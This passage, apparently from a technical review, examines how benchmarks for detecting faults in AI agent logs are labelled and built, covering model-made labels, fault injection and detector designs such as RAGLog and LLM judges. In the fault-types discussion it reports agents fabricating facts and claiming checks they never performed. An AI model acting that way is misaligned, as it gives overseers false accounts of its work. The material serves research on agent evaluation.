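Wang and colleagues also filtered out runs with missing records or incomplete tool outputs, very short runs, and some examples of error patterns that were too common. These steps make sense for comparing detectors, since matching a label that nobody can verify shows very little. But they also make the benchmark cleaner than the logs it came from. In the original collection, 900 runs (32%) had no labelled error. TELBench has no such runs, so it can't measure how often a detector raises false alarms on clean runs. It also can't test how detectors handle missing tool outputs, and the most common errors make up a smaller share of the benchmark than of the logs.

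Scoring the rejected runs separately, as Ma and colleagues split certain from doubtful labels, would be useful because a deployed detector will be used on both the kind of run the filter keeps and the kind it rejects. A benchmark's documentation should at least include how many runs the filter removed and why, so that users can tell how much of the original mix is missing.

### Labels that a model suggests

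In several of these projects, a language model reads the run first and suggests where the error is. People then accept, correct or reject the suggestion. The risk is anchoring, where seeing the suggestion biases annotators toward it. An annotator who starts with a plausible candidate may stop looking for a better one.

The amount of human work behind such labels varies. For TELBench, two models from different developers proposed as many candidate errors as they could in each run. Two of seven experts then read the whole run, checked each proposal, added errors the models had missed and settled disagreements. Each of the seven spent more than 300 hours on this, at least 45 minutes per run.

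Liang and colleagues also used a model to propose suspicious regions, but only one annotator labelled each run, so agreement between annotators cannot be measured. Measuring it would require a second annotator to label at least a sample of the runs independently. The comparison would be more informative if the second annotator worked without the model's suggestions.

Qi and colleagues gave their annotators suggestions from three models and published how often each suggestion matched the final label. They later tested the same models as detectors on the same runs:

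| Model | Suggestion matched label, τ²-Bench | Suggestion matched label, SWE-Bench Pro | Found labelled step in test, τ²-Bench | Found labelled step in test, SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.8% | 31.4% | 52.5% | 17.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.5% | 48.8% | 45.3% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.2% | 55.8% | 41.5% | 10.5% |

Match rates are higher for the suggestions partly because the models had more information at that stage, such as the details of the failing software tests. In the later test, the models had only the run and the fact that it had failed.

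If the annotators had simply followed one model's suggestions, that model should have had an advantage in the test. On τ²-Bench, the models rank in the same order by how often their suggestions matched the labels and by test score, which could mean either that Gemini influenced the labels or that it was the best at the task. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4's suggestions matched the labels most often, yet it scored lowest in the test. This is some evidence against a large advantage for any one model.

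All three annotators received the same suggestions, so anchoring on them may account for part of the κ of 0.91. To test this directly, researchers could show some annotators the run with the suggestions and others only the run, then compare their labels.

### Labels that models make

Labelling every stage of 3,134 runs by hand was not practical for Naveed and colleagues, so they used two language models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, as judges. Each judge received the question, the correct answer, the passages that support it and the full log. The judges recorded findings, such as which pieces of necessary information appear in the retrieved passages, and fixed rules turned these findings into labels. For example, the retriever was labelled faulty if none of its passages contained information needed for the answer. If the judges disagreed, a third model, Claude Opus 5.5, decided.

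The judges agreed on every stage in 1,133 of the 1,500 natural test runs, and the third model settled the disagreements in the other 367 (24%). It did the same in 38% of the runs with injected faults. These shares are much larger than the 6% of stages on which the judges disagreed, because a run counts as disputed if even one of its stages is.

The judges were given the correct answer and the supporting passages, which the detector never receives. They could therefore check facts that a model without this information would have to guess. This makes model-made labels more credible than they would be if the judges and the detector had the same information.

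Naveed and colleagues reviewed only 64 development runs by hand. In these runs, the answer was correct but the judges had called the generator faulty solely because of unsupported statements. They changed 19 of the labels, about 30%, because the judges had penalised harmless elaborations, common knowledge or cautious inferences. They had reason to suspect these labels, so 30% is not an estimate for the whole dataset. They did not correct the test labels in the same way, and no person validated them, so the test labels may still contain this kind of mistake.

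Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RECAST*, needed labels to train a detector that finds the root cause of a failure. Three models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6) each read a failed run and named a step, and the answers were then treated as votes:

| Result of the vote | Runs | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| All valid answers agreed | 766 | the models |
| Two of three agreed | 346 | the models |
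| No agreement | 384 | manual review |

People reviewed the runs where the models disagreed, but Jin and colleagues report no human check of the 1,112 runs where the models agreed. Voting removes mistakes that only one model makes, but not mistakes that two or three models share, and people who review only the disagreements will never find those shared mistakes.

Such mistakes are likely to be common. When Qi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 complete Who&When runs, it found the labelled step in 47% of the runs by automatically assembled agent teams and 28% of the Magentic-One runs. A step that three models agree on should be more reliable than one model's answer, but measuring the difference requires a sample labelled by people.

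Jin and colleagues trained their detector on the voted labels but tested it on Who&When and TraceElephant, whose labels come from people, so errors in the voted labels could not have directly inflated the test scores. The detector found the labelled step in 45% and 33% of the two groups of Who&When runs, more than any other method they compared, so the voted labels must have contained useful information.

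Li and colleagues had one main human annotator and used a model as a second reviewer for all their data. They report the model's agreement with the human separately from agreement between people, which they measured on 150 failures from GitHub and 80 from the research literature. Reporting the two separately is worth copying, because a model that agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other is a reasonable substitute for one more annotator. High agreement between two models does not support the same conclusion.

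### How wrong labels change the score

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are faulty. The labels miss 10% of the faults and mark 2% of the clean decisions as faulty:

| | Labelled faulty | Labelled clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really faulty | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Really clean | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

A perfect detector flags exactly the 50 faulty decisions. Against these labels, 45 of its flags count as correct and 5 as false alarms, and the 19 decisions wrongly labelled faulty count as misses. Its measured precision is 45/50, or 0.90, and its recall is 45/64, or 0.70. Its F1 is 90/(90 + 5 + 19), or 0.79.

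Most of the loss comes from the 2% error rate on clean decisions, because there are so many clean decisions. The perfect detector would score 0.95 if the only label errors were missed faults, and 0.84 if the only errors were clean decisions marked as faulty. If half of the 1,000 decisions were faulty, it would score 0.94 with the same two error rates.

Labels this noisy can still show respectable agreement. Two annotators who independently made errors at these rates would agree on 95% of decisions, with a κ of 0.61. That is within the range of the published figures above.

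The effect of label errors on a real detector's measured score depends on whether the detector makes the same errors. A detector that finds 40 of the 50 faults and flags 19 clean decisions has a true F1 of 0.73. If its errors are unrelated to the label errors, only about 36 of its 59 flags match a fault label, and its measured F1 is 0.59. If instead its 10 missed faults include the 5 that the labels miss, and its 19 false alarms are the same 19 clean decisions that the labels mark as faulty, all 59 flags match and its measured F1 is 0.96.

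| Detector | True F1 | F1 against the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Finds 40 faults, 19 false alarms, errors unrelated to the labels | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Finds 40 faults, 19 false alarms, errors shared with the labels | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Reproduces the labels exactly | 0.79 | 1.00 |

A mediocre detector can therefore score higher than a perfect one if it shares the labeller's errors. A detector and a labeller could share errors if they are the same language model or closely related ones, if both rely on the same faulty preprocessing, or if the detector was trained on labels from the same labeller.

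All three are possible in Naveed and colleagues' work. They trained RAGLog on development labels produced by the same procedure as the test labels, so it could have learned the judges' habits along with the faults. The two coding agents they compared it with received the written definitions but no labelled examples. Some of RAGLog's lead on natural runs (an F1 of 0.73, against 0.58 and 0.52) might come from this difference. But RAGLog may also have learned from the 19 corrected development labels to accept harmless elaborations that are still labelled as faults in the test set, which would lower its score.

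Naveed and colleagues also tested RAGLog with three language models. The versions that used Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5 Mini, which come from the companies that made the judges, scored 0.73 and 0.69. The version that used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which comes from a different company, scored 0.67. Errors shared by models and judges from the same company would produce this order, but it could equally reflect how good the models are. Human labels on a random sample of the test runs would help to separate the two explanations.

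Such a sample needs care because missed faults are harder to find than clean decisions wrongly labelled faulty. In the example, 19 of the 64 decisions labelled faulty are really clean, and a reviewer who rereads all 64 will find them quickly. The 5 missed faults are among 936 decisions labelled clean, and a random 100 of those would contain one only about half the time. Reviewing only the decisions where the detector and the labels disagree is faster, but it misses every error they share. It also means that corrections can only move the labels toward the detector, so the detector's score rises even when the remaining labels are wrong. Reviewers therefore also need to read a random sample of the decisions on which the detector and the labels agree, without seeing the label or the detector's output.

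## Getting labels by planting faults

Researchers can get labels by planting faults and recording where they put them, which is much faster than searching logs for faults. Engineers call this fault injection and have long used it to test how well software copes with failures. *Aegis* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) produced 9,533 labelled failures this way, while Who&When's annotators labelled 184. Fault injection also supplies faults that seldom occur naturally. For example, the natural runs that Naveed and colleagues collected contain too few embedder faults to measure how well a detector finds them.

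### Three ways to plant a fault

In a correct version of the support desk's refund run, the agent checks eligibility and then refunds €120. Suppose a researcher wants a run in which the agent refunds €210 by mistake.

The easiest way to plant a fault is to edit the log and change the amount in the issue_refund call. This needs no new run, and the researcher knows exactly which step is wrong. But the later steps stay the same. The tool's result and the agent's reply still give the amount as €120, so a detector can catch the fault by comparing two numbers, without checking the refund policy. The researcher could edit those lines as well, but would have to guess what the tool and the agent would have done.

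*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) inserts 14 types of error, such as a missing argument or a call to the wrong tool, into correct runs by agents that call several tools at once. In the easier of the benchmark's two levels, the error is always in the latest round of calls, so there are no later steps that could be inconsistent with it. Edited logs are therefore reasonable for testing a check before the next action, but less suitable for testing a review of the whole run.

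Another way is to restart the agent at the refund step with an instruction to make a mistake there. The agent writes the mistake itself and continues from it. Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, did this with teams of agents solving mathematics problems. They picked a step at random, restarted the agent there with a description of the error to make, and labelled that step as the decisive error if the run failed.

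The drawback is that prompting cannot guarantee a particular number or type of errors, because a model's output is partly random (*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, 2024). An agent told to refund too much might refund too little, or correct itself two steps later.

The third way is to let the agent run normally and alter one message in transit. For example, the agent requests a payment of €120, but the payment tool receives a request for €210 and confirms that amount. The researcher controls the change exactly, and everything after it is a real reaction. The agent may notice the wrong amount or pass it on to the customer. This method requires a full run for every fault and access to the traffic between the agent and its tools. The log also can't be kept on the agent's side, because it would show a request for €120 followed by a confirmation of €210.

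### Five pipelines and a live injector

Naveed and colleagues built part of the RAGLog Faults dataset by altering live calls. The dataset contains natural and injected faults from the same document-search pipelines, labelled by the same procedure. They used five open-source pipelines: RAGFlow, LightRAG, Quivr, Onyx and Verba. All five turn the question into a vector, retrieve passages and generate an answer. Two also rewrite the question first, and three rerank the passages.

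The test questions came from three collections, one with generated documents on finance, law and medicine, and two with real queries to Google and Bing. Running 100 questions from each collection through each pipeline gave the 1,500 natural test runs. The answer was wrong in 357 runs, which are separate from the 202 faulty runs that still ended in a correct answer. In 252 of the 357, a stage before the generator was faulty, so a developer who checked only the answer would often look for the fault in the wrong stage.

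The injector runs in a proxy, a program that relays the pipeline's calls to outside services. When a call belongs to the chosen stage, the injector changes the call's input or output, puts the change into the format the service expects and forwards the call. The pipeline's code stays the same. The injector cannot plant faults in stages that make no call through the proxy, so RAGFlow, Quivr and Verba have no injected retriever faults.

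Naveed and colleagues injected faults only into questions that the pipeline had originally handled without a fault. This gave 634 labelled runs, from which they chose 480 for the final test set, 30 for each of the 16 possible combinations of pipeline and stage:

| Stage | What the injector did | Runs | Judges confirmed a fault at that stage | Confirmed faults with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
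| Rewriter | added a wrong year, swapped in a similar entity, or dropped a detail | 60 | 60 (100%) | 17 |
| Embedder | cut the question in half or misspelled its key name | 150 | 150 (100%) | 19 |
| Retriever | withheld the passages with the evidence | 60 | 50 (83%) | 49 |
| Reranker | moved evidence below the cut-off | 60 | 29 (48%) | 26 |
| Generator | placed the evidence among passages about similar entities | 150 | 33 (22%) | 17 |
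| All | | 480 | 322 (67%) | 128 |

### Faults that the pipeline absorbs

The judges did not know whether or where the injector had acted. They confirmed a fault at the targeted stage in only 345 of the 634 runs (54%). In most of the others, the pipeline still worked despite the change. For example, when the injector demoted one of several useful passages, the remaining ones were usually enough, and only 9 of 30 such injections produced a reranker fault.

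Injecting a fault into a stage is therefore not enough to label that stage faulty. If Naveed and colleagues had marked the targeted stage as faulty in all 634 runs, 289 of those labels would have contradicted their own judges. Against those labels, a detector that always agreed with the judges would have had a recall of 54% on the targeted stages.

The confirmation rates also depend on how closely the definition of a fault matches what the injector changes. Under the judges' rules, an embedder is faulty if it receives misspelled or incomplete text, which is what the injector gave it. All 74 misspellings therefore counted as faults, although only three led to a wrong answer. A generator is faulty only if its answer is bad, and the injector gives it confusing material but never changes the answer. The 33 confirmed generator faults are therefore the generator's own mistakes, which makes them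 closer to natural faults than anything else in the table.

Kong and colleagues, like Feng and colleagues, use a different filter, keeping a run with a planted error only if it fails. In *Aegis*, a language model either alters an agent's prompt or replaces its output. Between 34% and 77% of these attempts made the run fail, depending on the agent system. The original runs had all succeeded under settings meant to make them repeatable, which makes it more likely that the planted errors caused the failures.

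This filter fits the decisive-error definition, which also excludes bad decisions that happen to do no harm. It would remove 194 of the 322 confirmed faults in RAGLog Faults, because those runs ended in a correct answer.

Kong and colleagues also compared their planned labels with human judgment. Three experts each classified the root cause of 100 injected runs without seeing the labels. Agreement between the experts was 0.85 (Fleiss' kappa), and agreement between the experts and the planned labels averaged 0.81. This is good evidence that the errors are of the intended type, but not that the labels name the right agent, because the experts classified only the type of error. The average run also contains 2.6 planted errors, so a single root cause covers only part of the label.

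### Are injected faults easier to find?

Naveed and colleagues ran three detectors on both test sets. RAGLog feeds the results of many small checks into trained classifiers. The other two are the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which read the same logs.

| Detector | F1, natural | F1, injected | Recall, natural | Recall, injected | False-alarm rate, natural | False-alarm rate, injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
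| RAGLog | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 4.6% | 5.3% |
| Claude Code | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Codex | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 1.6% | 1.4% |

All three F1 scores are higher on the injected runs. F1 would have risen even if the faults were equally hard to find, because a larger share of the stages are faulty: 419 of 1,978 (21%), compared with 11% in the natural set. The selection of runs contributed to this, since Naveed and colleagues preferred confirmed injections and kept 322 of the 345 confirmed ones but only 158 of the 289 others. Some injected changes, such as a wrong year in the rewritten question, may also be easier to spot in a log, as Naveed and colleagues suggest.

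If RAGLog kept its natural recall and false-alarm rate on 1,000 stages, 212 of them faulty, it would flag 165 of the faulty stages and 36 of the 788 clean ones. Its F1 would be 330/(330 + 36 + 47), or 0.80, so the fault rate alone accounts for about 0.07 of the 0.11 difference. The same calculation raises Claude Code only from 0.58 to 0.61 and Codex from 0.52 to 0.55, so most of their improvement has another cause.

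Their recall did go up, but the two sets contain different faults. Here is the recall for each stage, with the natural figure first:

| Stage | Share of natural faults | Share of injected faults | RAGLog | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter | 6% | 18% | 0.76, 0.87 | 0.21, 0.79 | 0.02, 0.82 |
| Embedder | 1% | 38% | 0.00, 0.91 | 0.00, 0.89 | 0.00, 0.94 |
| Retriever | 34% | 16% | 0.87, 0.82 | 0.65, 0.42 | 0.69, 0.66 |
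| Reranker | 9% | 9% | 0.77, 0.94 | 0.50, 0.67 | 0.42, 0.61 |
| Generator | 49% | 19% | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.36, 0.41 | 0.25, 0.38 |

Injected rewriter and embedder faults are far easier for the coding agents to detect than natural ones, and they make up more than half of the injected set. Injected retriever faults are no easier than natural ones for any detector, and they are much harder for Claude Code. RAGLog's recall on generator faults, where the injector only provokes a mistake, is the same in the injected and natural sets.

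We can correct for the mix by weighting each stage's recall and false-alarm rate on injected runs by the number of times that stage was faulty or clean in the natural runs. The F1 scores on injected faults then become 0.73 for RAGLog, 0.61 for Claude Code and 0.65 for Codex. This removes all of RAGLog's advantage on injected runs over natural ones, and nearly all of Claude Code's. Codex still scores higher than the 0.52 it gets on natural runs.

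Some of the remaining difference for Codex may come from how it received the logs. Each natural session held 50 questions and each injected session about 10. Codex used about $0.037 of computation per question on the natural runs and $0.107 on the injected ones, so it may have examined the injected runs more closely. The corrected scores are rough because the injected set has only 80 generator faults and 67 retriever faults. The correction adjusts for the mix of stages, but not for the types of fault within a stage.

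The embedder results suggest a risk in training on injected faults. RAGLog found 91% of the injected embedder faults but none of the 10 natural ones. Of the 60 embedder faults in its training data, 56 came from injected runs, and one of its checks looks specifically for misspelled words. RAGLog may therefore have learned to recognise traces of the injection. However, the two labelling models agreed poorly on embedders, and all three detectors missed all 10 natural faults, so some of the labels on those 10 may be wrong.

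### Which faults the researcher thinks of

An injected test set contains only the faults that somebody chose to plant, so a detector's recall on it depends on the mix they chose. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a benchmark's own grader detected 91% of 416 injected faults but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a laboratory check, and these made up nearly all of its misses. If half of the planted faults had been skipped checks, its recall would have been about 50%. The omission also occurs naturally. Among 587 unmodified runs that the grader had accepted, a rule-based checker flagged 9 in which the agent had not looked up the laboratory result it needed.

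It helps to base the fault types on observed failures. Naveed and colleagues chose types that other studies had reported and that resembled their own natural faults, and Kong and colleagues used a list of 14 error types drawn from more than 150 real failures. But the proportions can still be wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), fabrication was the second most common kind of natural fault, at 26%. In these cases, an agent made up a fact, claimed a check it had never done, or sent a tool a placeholder instead of a real argument and the tool reported success. In another 11% of faults, the agent misread or dropped an observation, like the July column in the flight booking. An injector that plants only wrong tools and missing arguments would produce few faults of either kind.

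*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) directly measures how well injected errors match real ones in multiplication problems. The researchers collected 100 reasoning traces in which a model had miscalculated, then sampled repeatedly from their injector and found that it reproduced nearly all of the same errors exactly. Training on the injected errors still did not teach models to correct themselves, so a close match by this measure did not guarantee that the errors were useful. Exact matching works only for short, standard errors such as a wrong number, so for tool calls researchers would have to compare categories of fault.

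The number of faults per run also affects a detector's score. With one planted fault in an otherwise clean run, a detector that reports only its most suspicious step can get a perfect score. The same detector would miss most of the errors in the failed runs that Qi and colleagues labelled in full, which have an average of 7.6 local errors each. The harder level of *ParaRecover* has several errors in a run, some of which spread to later rounds. In RAGLog Faults, runs with any fault have an average of 1.3 faulty stages in the injected set and 1.2 in the natural set. The difference is small because injected faults often cause others later in the run.

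### Positions and tell-tale traces

Feng and colleagues planted faults at random positions, while the decisive errors in Who&When cluster near the start of the run. To measure the effect of position, they also assembled separate sets in which most faults came early, in the middle or late in the run.

Their method returns a block of steps that should contain the decisive error 80% of the time, after calibration on labelled runs from the same set. One version removes steps only from the end of the run. For one agent system, this version used scores from a language model that was barely better than chance at telling faulty steps from clean ones. It could still discard 64% of the steps when most faults were early and 20% when most were late. With scores from a much better, fine-tuned model, the figures were 65% and 20%. The reduction therefore came almost entirely from the usual position of the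 faults, and a detector could learn the same shortcut from any test set with predictable fault positions.

Injection can also leave traces in the text. Kong and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on their injected runs, and its F1 for naming the faulty agents rose from 36% to 77% on new injected runs but only from 50% to 51% on the human-labelled Who&When runs. Another model improved from 28% to 45% on Who&When, so some of the training carries over. But with more than two passes through the training data, scores kept rising on injected runs and fell on Who&When. Kong and colleagues conclude that the model was beginning to learn the style of the synthetic data.

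They also used a model to turn the full text of each run into a vector, and the vectors for injected and human-labelled runs largely overlapped. This rules out an obvious difference in subject or vocabulary. It is weaker evidence that the injection left no traces, because one odd sentence in a long log barely changes the run's vector, but a trained detector can learn to spot it.

Absorbed injections offer a better test because they cause no fault. A detector that responds to the injection itself should flag these runs more often than ordinary clean ones. RAGLog flagged 14.3% of the injected runs that the judges had labelled fault-free and 13.6% of the fault-free natural runs, so the injections seem to have made little difference. Naveed and colleagues, however, take the 14.3% as a sign that some checks respond to disturbances that are not faults.

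Clean runs can be artificial too. Those in Mohammadi's support desk are built to satisfy every written rule, so a detector based on those rules cannot raise a false alarm on them. Its false-alarm rate could be much higher on real runs, where agents may depart from the rules without causing harm.

### The same argument about software bugs

Software testers have argued for decades about whether planted bugs can substitute for real ones. In mutation testing, a tool makes many small changes to a program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and counts how many of the changed versions, called mutants, a set of tests detects. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them, and they distort the count in the same way as absorbed faults.

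*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just et al., 2014) compared mutants with 357 real bugs from five open-source programs. Tests that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real bugs, even after accounting for how much of the code they ran. However, 27% of the real bugs had no such link to the common types of mutant. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis et al., 2018) later found only weak correlations between detecting mutants and detecting real bugs among test sets of the same size.

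Both studies test whether planted bugs can be used to rank sets of tests correctly, which is a more modest aim than predicting how many real bugs the tests will catch. RAGLog Faults provides mixed evidence even for the ranking. RAGLog comes first on both injected and natural runs, but its lead over Codex is 0.02 on the injected runs, which is not statistically significant, and 0.21 on the natural ones. Codex is ahead of Claude Code on injected runs but behind it on natural runs. A developer with only the injected results might reasonably have picked Codex.

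Developers can sometimes replay real bugs instead. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) injects 21 types of fault into data pipelines but also collects real incidents from public code repositories. It keeps an incident if the version before the repair reproduces the problem and the version after it does not. An agent developer could similarly restore an old prompt or tool description that had caused trouble. This gives realistic faults with a known source, but only ones that somebody noticed and repaired.

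### Checks for an injected test set

- Ask labellers who don't know where the faults are to confirm each one, and publish the number of injections that had no effect. Keep these runs as clean examples.
- State whether the test set includes faults that left the final result correct.
- Report recall for each type of fault, the false-alarm rate and the fault rate, so that readers can recalculate the scores for another mix.
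- Label a random sample of natural runs from the same pipeline, and compare the types, positions and number of faults per run.
- Make harmless changes with the same injector, such as rewording a question without altering its meaning. If the detector flags these more often than untouched runs, it is probably responding to the editing.
- Score a simple rule that sees only the position of each step. If it does nearly as well as the detector, the positions are too predictable.
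- Keep some types of fault out of the training data, and ideally plant them with a different injector.
- Where possible, keep the clean parent of each faulty run, as Mohammadi does, so that the detector's verdicts on the two can be compared.
- Give all detectors the injected and natural logs in batches of the same size.

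## Building the detector

Once a developer has labelled runs to test on, the detector can be anything from a few lines of code to a trained classifier. Simple designs take almost no effort or computation, and their verdicts are easy to explain. A more complex design usually needs more labels, more computation or more access to a model, so it is worth using only if it finds faults that simpler ones miss.

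### Rules and schema checks

A rule reads one or more log entries and returns pass or fail within milliseconds. The most common kind is a schema check, which tests whether a tool call has the required fields in the required format. Rules can also check the order of events, for example by rejecting a refund unless an eligibility check has already passed.

Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFixer*, describe fifteen checking tools for CUGA, a multi-agent system from IBM. Four of them are ordinary code:

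- One looks for odd characters and encoding errors.
- One looks for excessive repetition, such as a long string of brackets.
- One runs a parser over any Python code that an agent writes.
- One compares the input with the output and reports values that the agent cut short, changed or invented.

These mistakes sound trivial, but output that the next component could not read accounted for nearly 38% of CUGA's task failures in production.

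Rules miss values that are valid in form but wrong for the request. A schema check accepts a refund of €210 when the correct amount is €120, or a ticket for 14 July when the request was for 14 June. A developer could add a rule that compares the two dates, but only after thinking of that mistake.

AgentFixer checks schemas with a language model, presumably because CUGA's prompts describe many of the formats in prose. Code is the better choice where a formal schema exists.

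### Language models as judges

The other eleven tools in AgentFixer are LLM judges. One checks whether the action in an agent's output matches the reasoning the agent gave for it, and assigns a severity between 0 and 1. Another looks for contradictions in the agent's standing instructions alone, so it can find the source of a fault before any run. Each judge also explains its verdict and suggests three corrections. Other judges grade every decision against a rubric. Du and colleagues, for example, used scores from 0 to 100.

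Judges can find errors of meaning, but they can also flag far too much. Mulian and colleagues report detection rates of 64% to 88% and note that many of the issues did not make a run fail. They give no precision or recall, so the number of false alarms is unknown. When most calls are flagged, a developer has little guidance on where to look first.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the flags were useful. Mulian and colleagues rewrote CUGA's prompts to address the problems they had found, then tested CUGA on 204 web tasks with three attempts at each. The share of tasks solved at least once rose from 38% to 46% with Llama 4 Maverick and from 35% to 42% with Mistral Medium. At least some of the flags probably pointed to real problems, although careful rewriting might have helped without them.

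Judges may also overlook faults in runs that end well. Naveed and colleagues found 202 natural runs that had a faulty stage but still gave a correct answer. Claude Code named at least one faulty stage in 29% of these runs and Codex in 16%, although their instructions covered such faults. When the answer was wrong, the figures were 63% and 58%, so both agents seem to have relied heavily on whether the answer looked right. RAGLog, which checks every stage separately, named at least one faulty stage in 71% of the runs with correct answers and 85% of those with wrong answers.

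### Three ways to search a failed log

Zhang and colleagues tested three procedures for finding the decisive error in the failed runs of Who&When:

- **All-at-once.** The model reads the whole log and names the responsible agent and the step.
- **Step-by-step.** The model reads the log one step at a time and says after each whether it contains a mistake. The search stops at the first yes.
- **Binary search.** The model reads the whole log and says which half contains the error. It then does the same with that half, until one step is left.

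The 2025 results became the usual baseline for this task. All-at-once was the most accurate at naming the agent, at 53.5%, and step-by-step was the most accurate at finding the exact step, at 14.2%. Each figure is an average over two groups of runs, each tested with and without the task's correct answer in the prompt. One group contains runs of at most ten steps by automatically assembled teams. The other contains Magentic-One runs, which average 52 steps and can reach 130. In runs of 93 steps or more, all three procedures found almost none of the errors.

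Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, repeated the test with GPT-5 on half of the runs. The table gives the share of runs in which each procedure found the labelled step without the correct answer. Tokens are the word fragments by which providers charge for a model:

| Procedure | Tokens per long run | GPT-4o (2025), short runs | GPT-4o (2025), long runs | GPT-5 (2026), short runs | GPT-5 (2026), long runs |
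|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 17,106 | 13.5% | 3.5% | 18.5% | 4.6% |
| Step-by-step | 87,720 | 15.3% | 8.8% | 24.3% | 18.4% |
| Binary search | 34,659 | 16.6% | 6.9% | 41.8% | 21.8% |

The step-by-step procedure stops at the first step the model flags, so a false alarm often keeps it from reaching an error that comes late. In the long runs, about 15 steps come before the labelled one on average. If the model wrongly flags 5% of clean steps, it gets past all 15 with a probability of 0.95¹⁵, or 46%. In the short runs, about three steps come first, and the probability is 86%. The model also has to judge each step without seeing what followed.

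Binary search succeeds only if every choice is right. A typical long run has 32 steps and requires five choices, while a run of ten steps requires three or four. GPT-4o's scores are consistent with each choice being right about 58% of the time, barely better than chance. GPT-5's scores correspond to about 75%. A moderate improvement in the accuracy of each choice can therefore triple the final score, which may be why binary search gained the most from the newer model. Binary search uses twice as many tokens as all-at-once because the model reads the whole log, then half of it, then a quarter, and so on.

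Zhang and colleagues also combined two of the procedures, using all-at-once to choose the agent and then searching only that agent's steps one by one. The combination found the labelled step in 12.3% of the long runs, compared with 7.9% for step-by-step alone, but it used 149,177 tokens per run.

Two comparisons show how low the early scores were. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a random guess finds 19% of the labelled steps in the short runs, which is more than any of the three GPT-4o scores in the table. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues put it at 12%, which fits better with an average length of 8.7 steps. They also tested a rule that ignores the content of the log and always picks the longest step. It was right in 16% to 19% of the short runs, depending on how they measured length, and in 20% of the long ones, where it did better than GPT-4o with any of the three procedures.

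The prompt was partly responsible for GPT-4o's low score on the long runs. In Ma and colleagues' test, numbering the steps and adding a reminder of the annotators' instructions raised that score from 6% to 24%. A model that has to count entries in a long log can recognise the error and still report the wrong step number, so it makes sense to number the steps before trying a more elaborate method.

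More elaborate methods have improved the scores further. ErrorProbe splits the work among several model calls, which tag possible failures, trace which parts of the log depend on each other, and investigate before a final call names the step. With GPT-5, it found the labelled step in 49% of the short runs but only 16% of the long ones. SOAP, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' own method, found it in 48% of the short runs and 34% of the long ones. Jin and colleagues' trained detector scored similarly, at 45% and 33%, as did Claude Opus 4.6 in Qi and colleagues' test, at 47% and 28%. These comparisons are rough because the tests used different subsets of the runs. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' test sets were also small, with 63 short runs and 29 long ones, so a single long run changes the score by 3.4 percentage points.

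Several different methods have reached nearly 50% on the short runs. They may all be missing the same hard cases, but wrong labels could also be limiting their scores, since Ma and colleagues doubted the labels of about half the runs they reviewed.

Long runs remain difficult for detectors. On TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, which average 29 steps, the highest score in Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' comparison was 30% when detectors were not given the correct answer. On the programming runs that Qi and colleagues labelled, which average 120 steps, the best of three models found 17% of the faulty decisions.

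### RAGLog: many small checks and a trained classifier

RAGLog's detector reads a document-search pipeline's calls to outside services. For each stage, it returns a probability that the stage is faulty, a verdict and a short explanation. Code and model calls measure specific properties of a run, and a classifier learns from labelled runs how much each measurement matters. Finding the evidence and weighing it are therefore separate steps, whereas a judge that reads a whole log has to do both at once.

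RAGLog first works out which stage made each call and puts the contents into a common format. Fixed rules sorted all 80,778 calls from the five pipelines correctly, and a language model handles formats that the rules do not cover. Three kinds of check then turn the run into numbers:

- Rule checks compare words. For example, they count the names, numbers and dates in the user's question that are missing from the rewritten question.
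- Embedding checks turn texts into vectors with a small local model and measure how similar they are, such as the question and the best passage retrieved.
- Five calls to a small language model, Claude Haiku 5.5 by default, look for errors of meaning. Most return a confidence from 0 to 100 for each type of fault.

One of the five calls, the evidence flow check, traces facts through the pipeline. The model lists the facts needed to answer the question and looks for each one in the passages and the answer. A fact that appears in none of the retrieved passages suggests a faulty retriever. A fact that appears only in passages the reranker dropped suggests a faulty reranker, and one that the generator received but left out of the answer suggests a faulty generator.

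Each stage has its own classifier, which uses the measurements from every stage. It averages the probabilities from three models. Logistic regression (LR) adds up the measurements with learned weights and converts the total into a probability. Gradient-boosted trees (GB) are a series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before. Extremely randomised trees (ET) are 300 trees with partly random splits, whose outputs are averaged. The probability that stage s is faulty, given the measurements x, is

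p_s(x) = ⅓ p_LR(x) + ½ p_GB(x) + ⅙ p_ET(x).

For example, if the three models assign probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.45 to a retriever, the result is 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.075, or 0.425. The verdict then depends on the threshold for retrievers.

A threshold should be chosen on runs the models were not trained on, because models are overconfident about examples they have learned. Naveed and colleagues divided the 1,000 development runs into three parts, keeping all runs of the same question in the same part. They trained on two parts and scored the third, rotating until every run had a score. They did this with three different divisions. For each stage, they then chose the threshold with the highest F1 among those that flagged at most 10% of clean stages.

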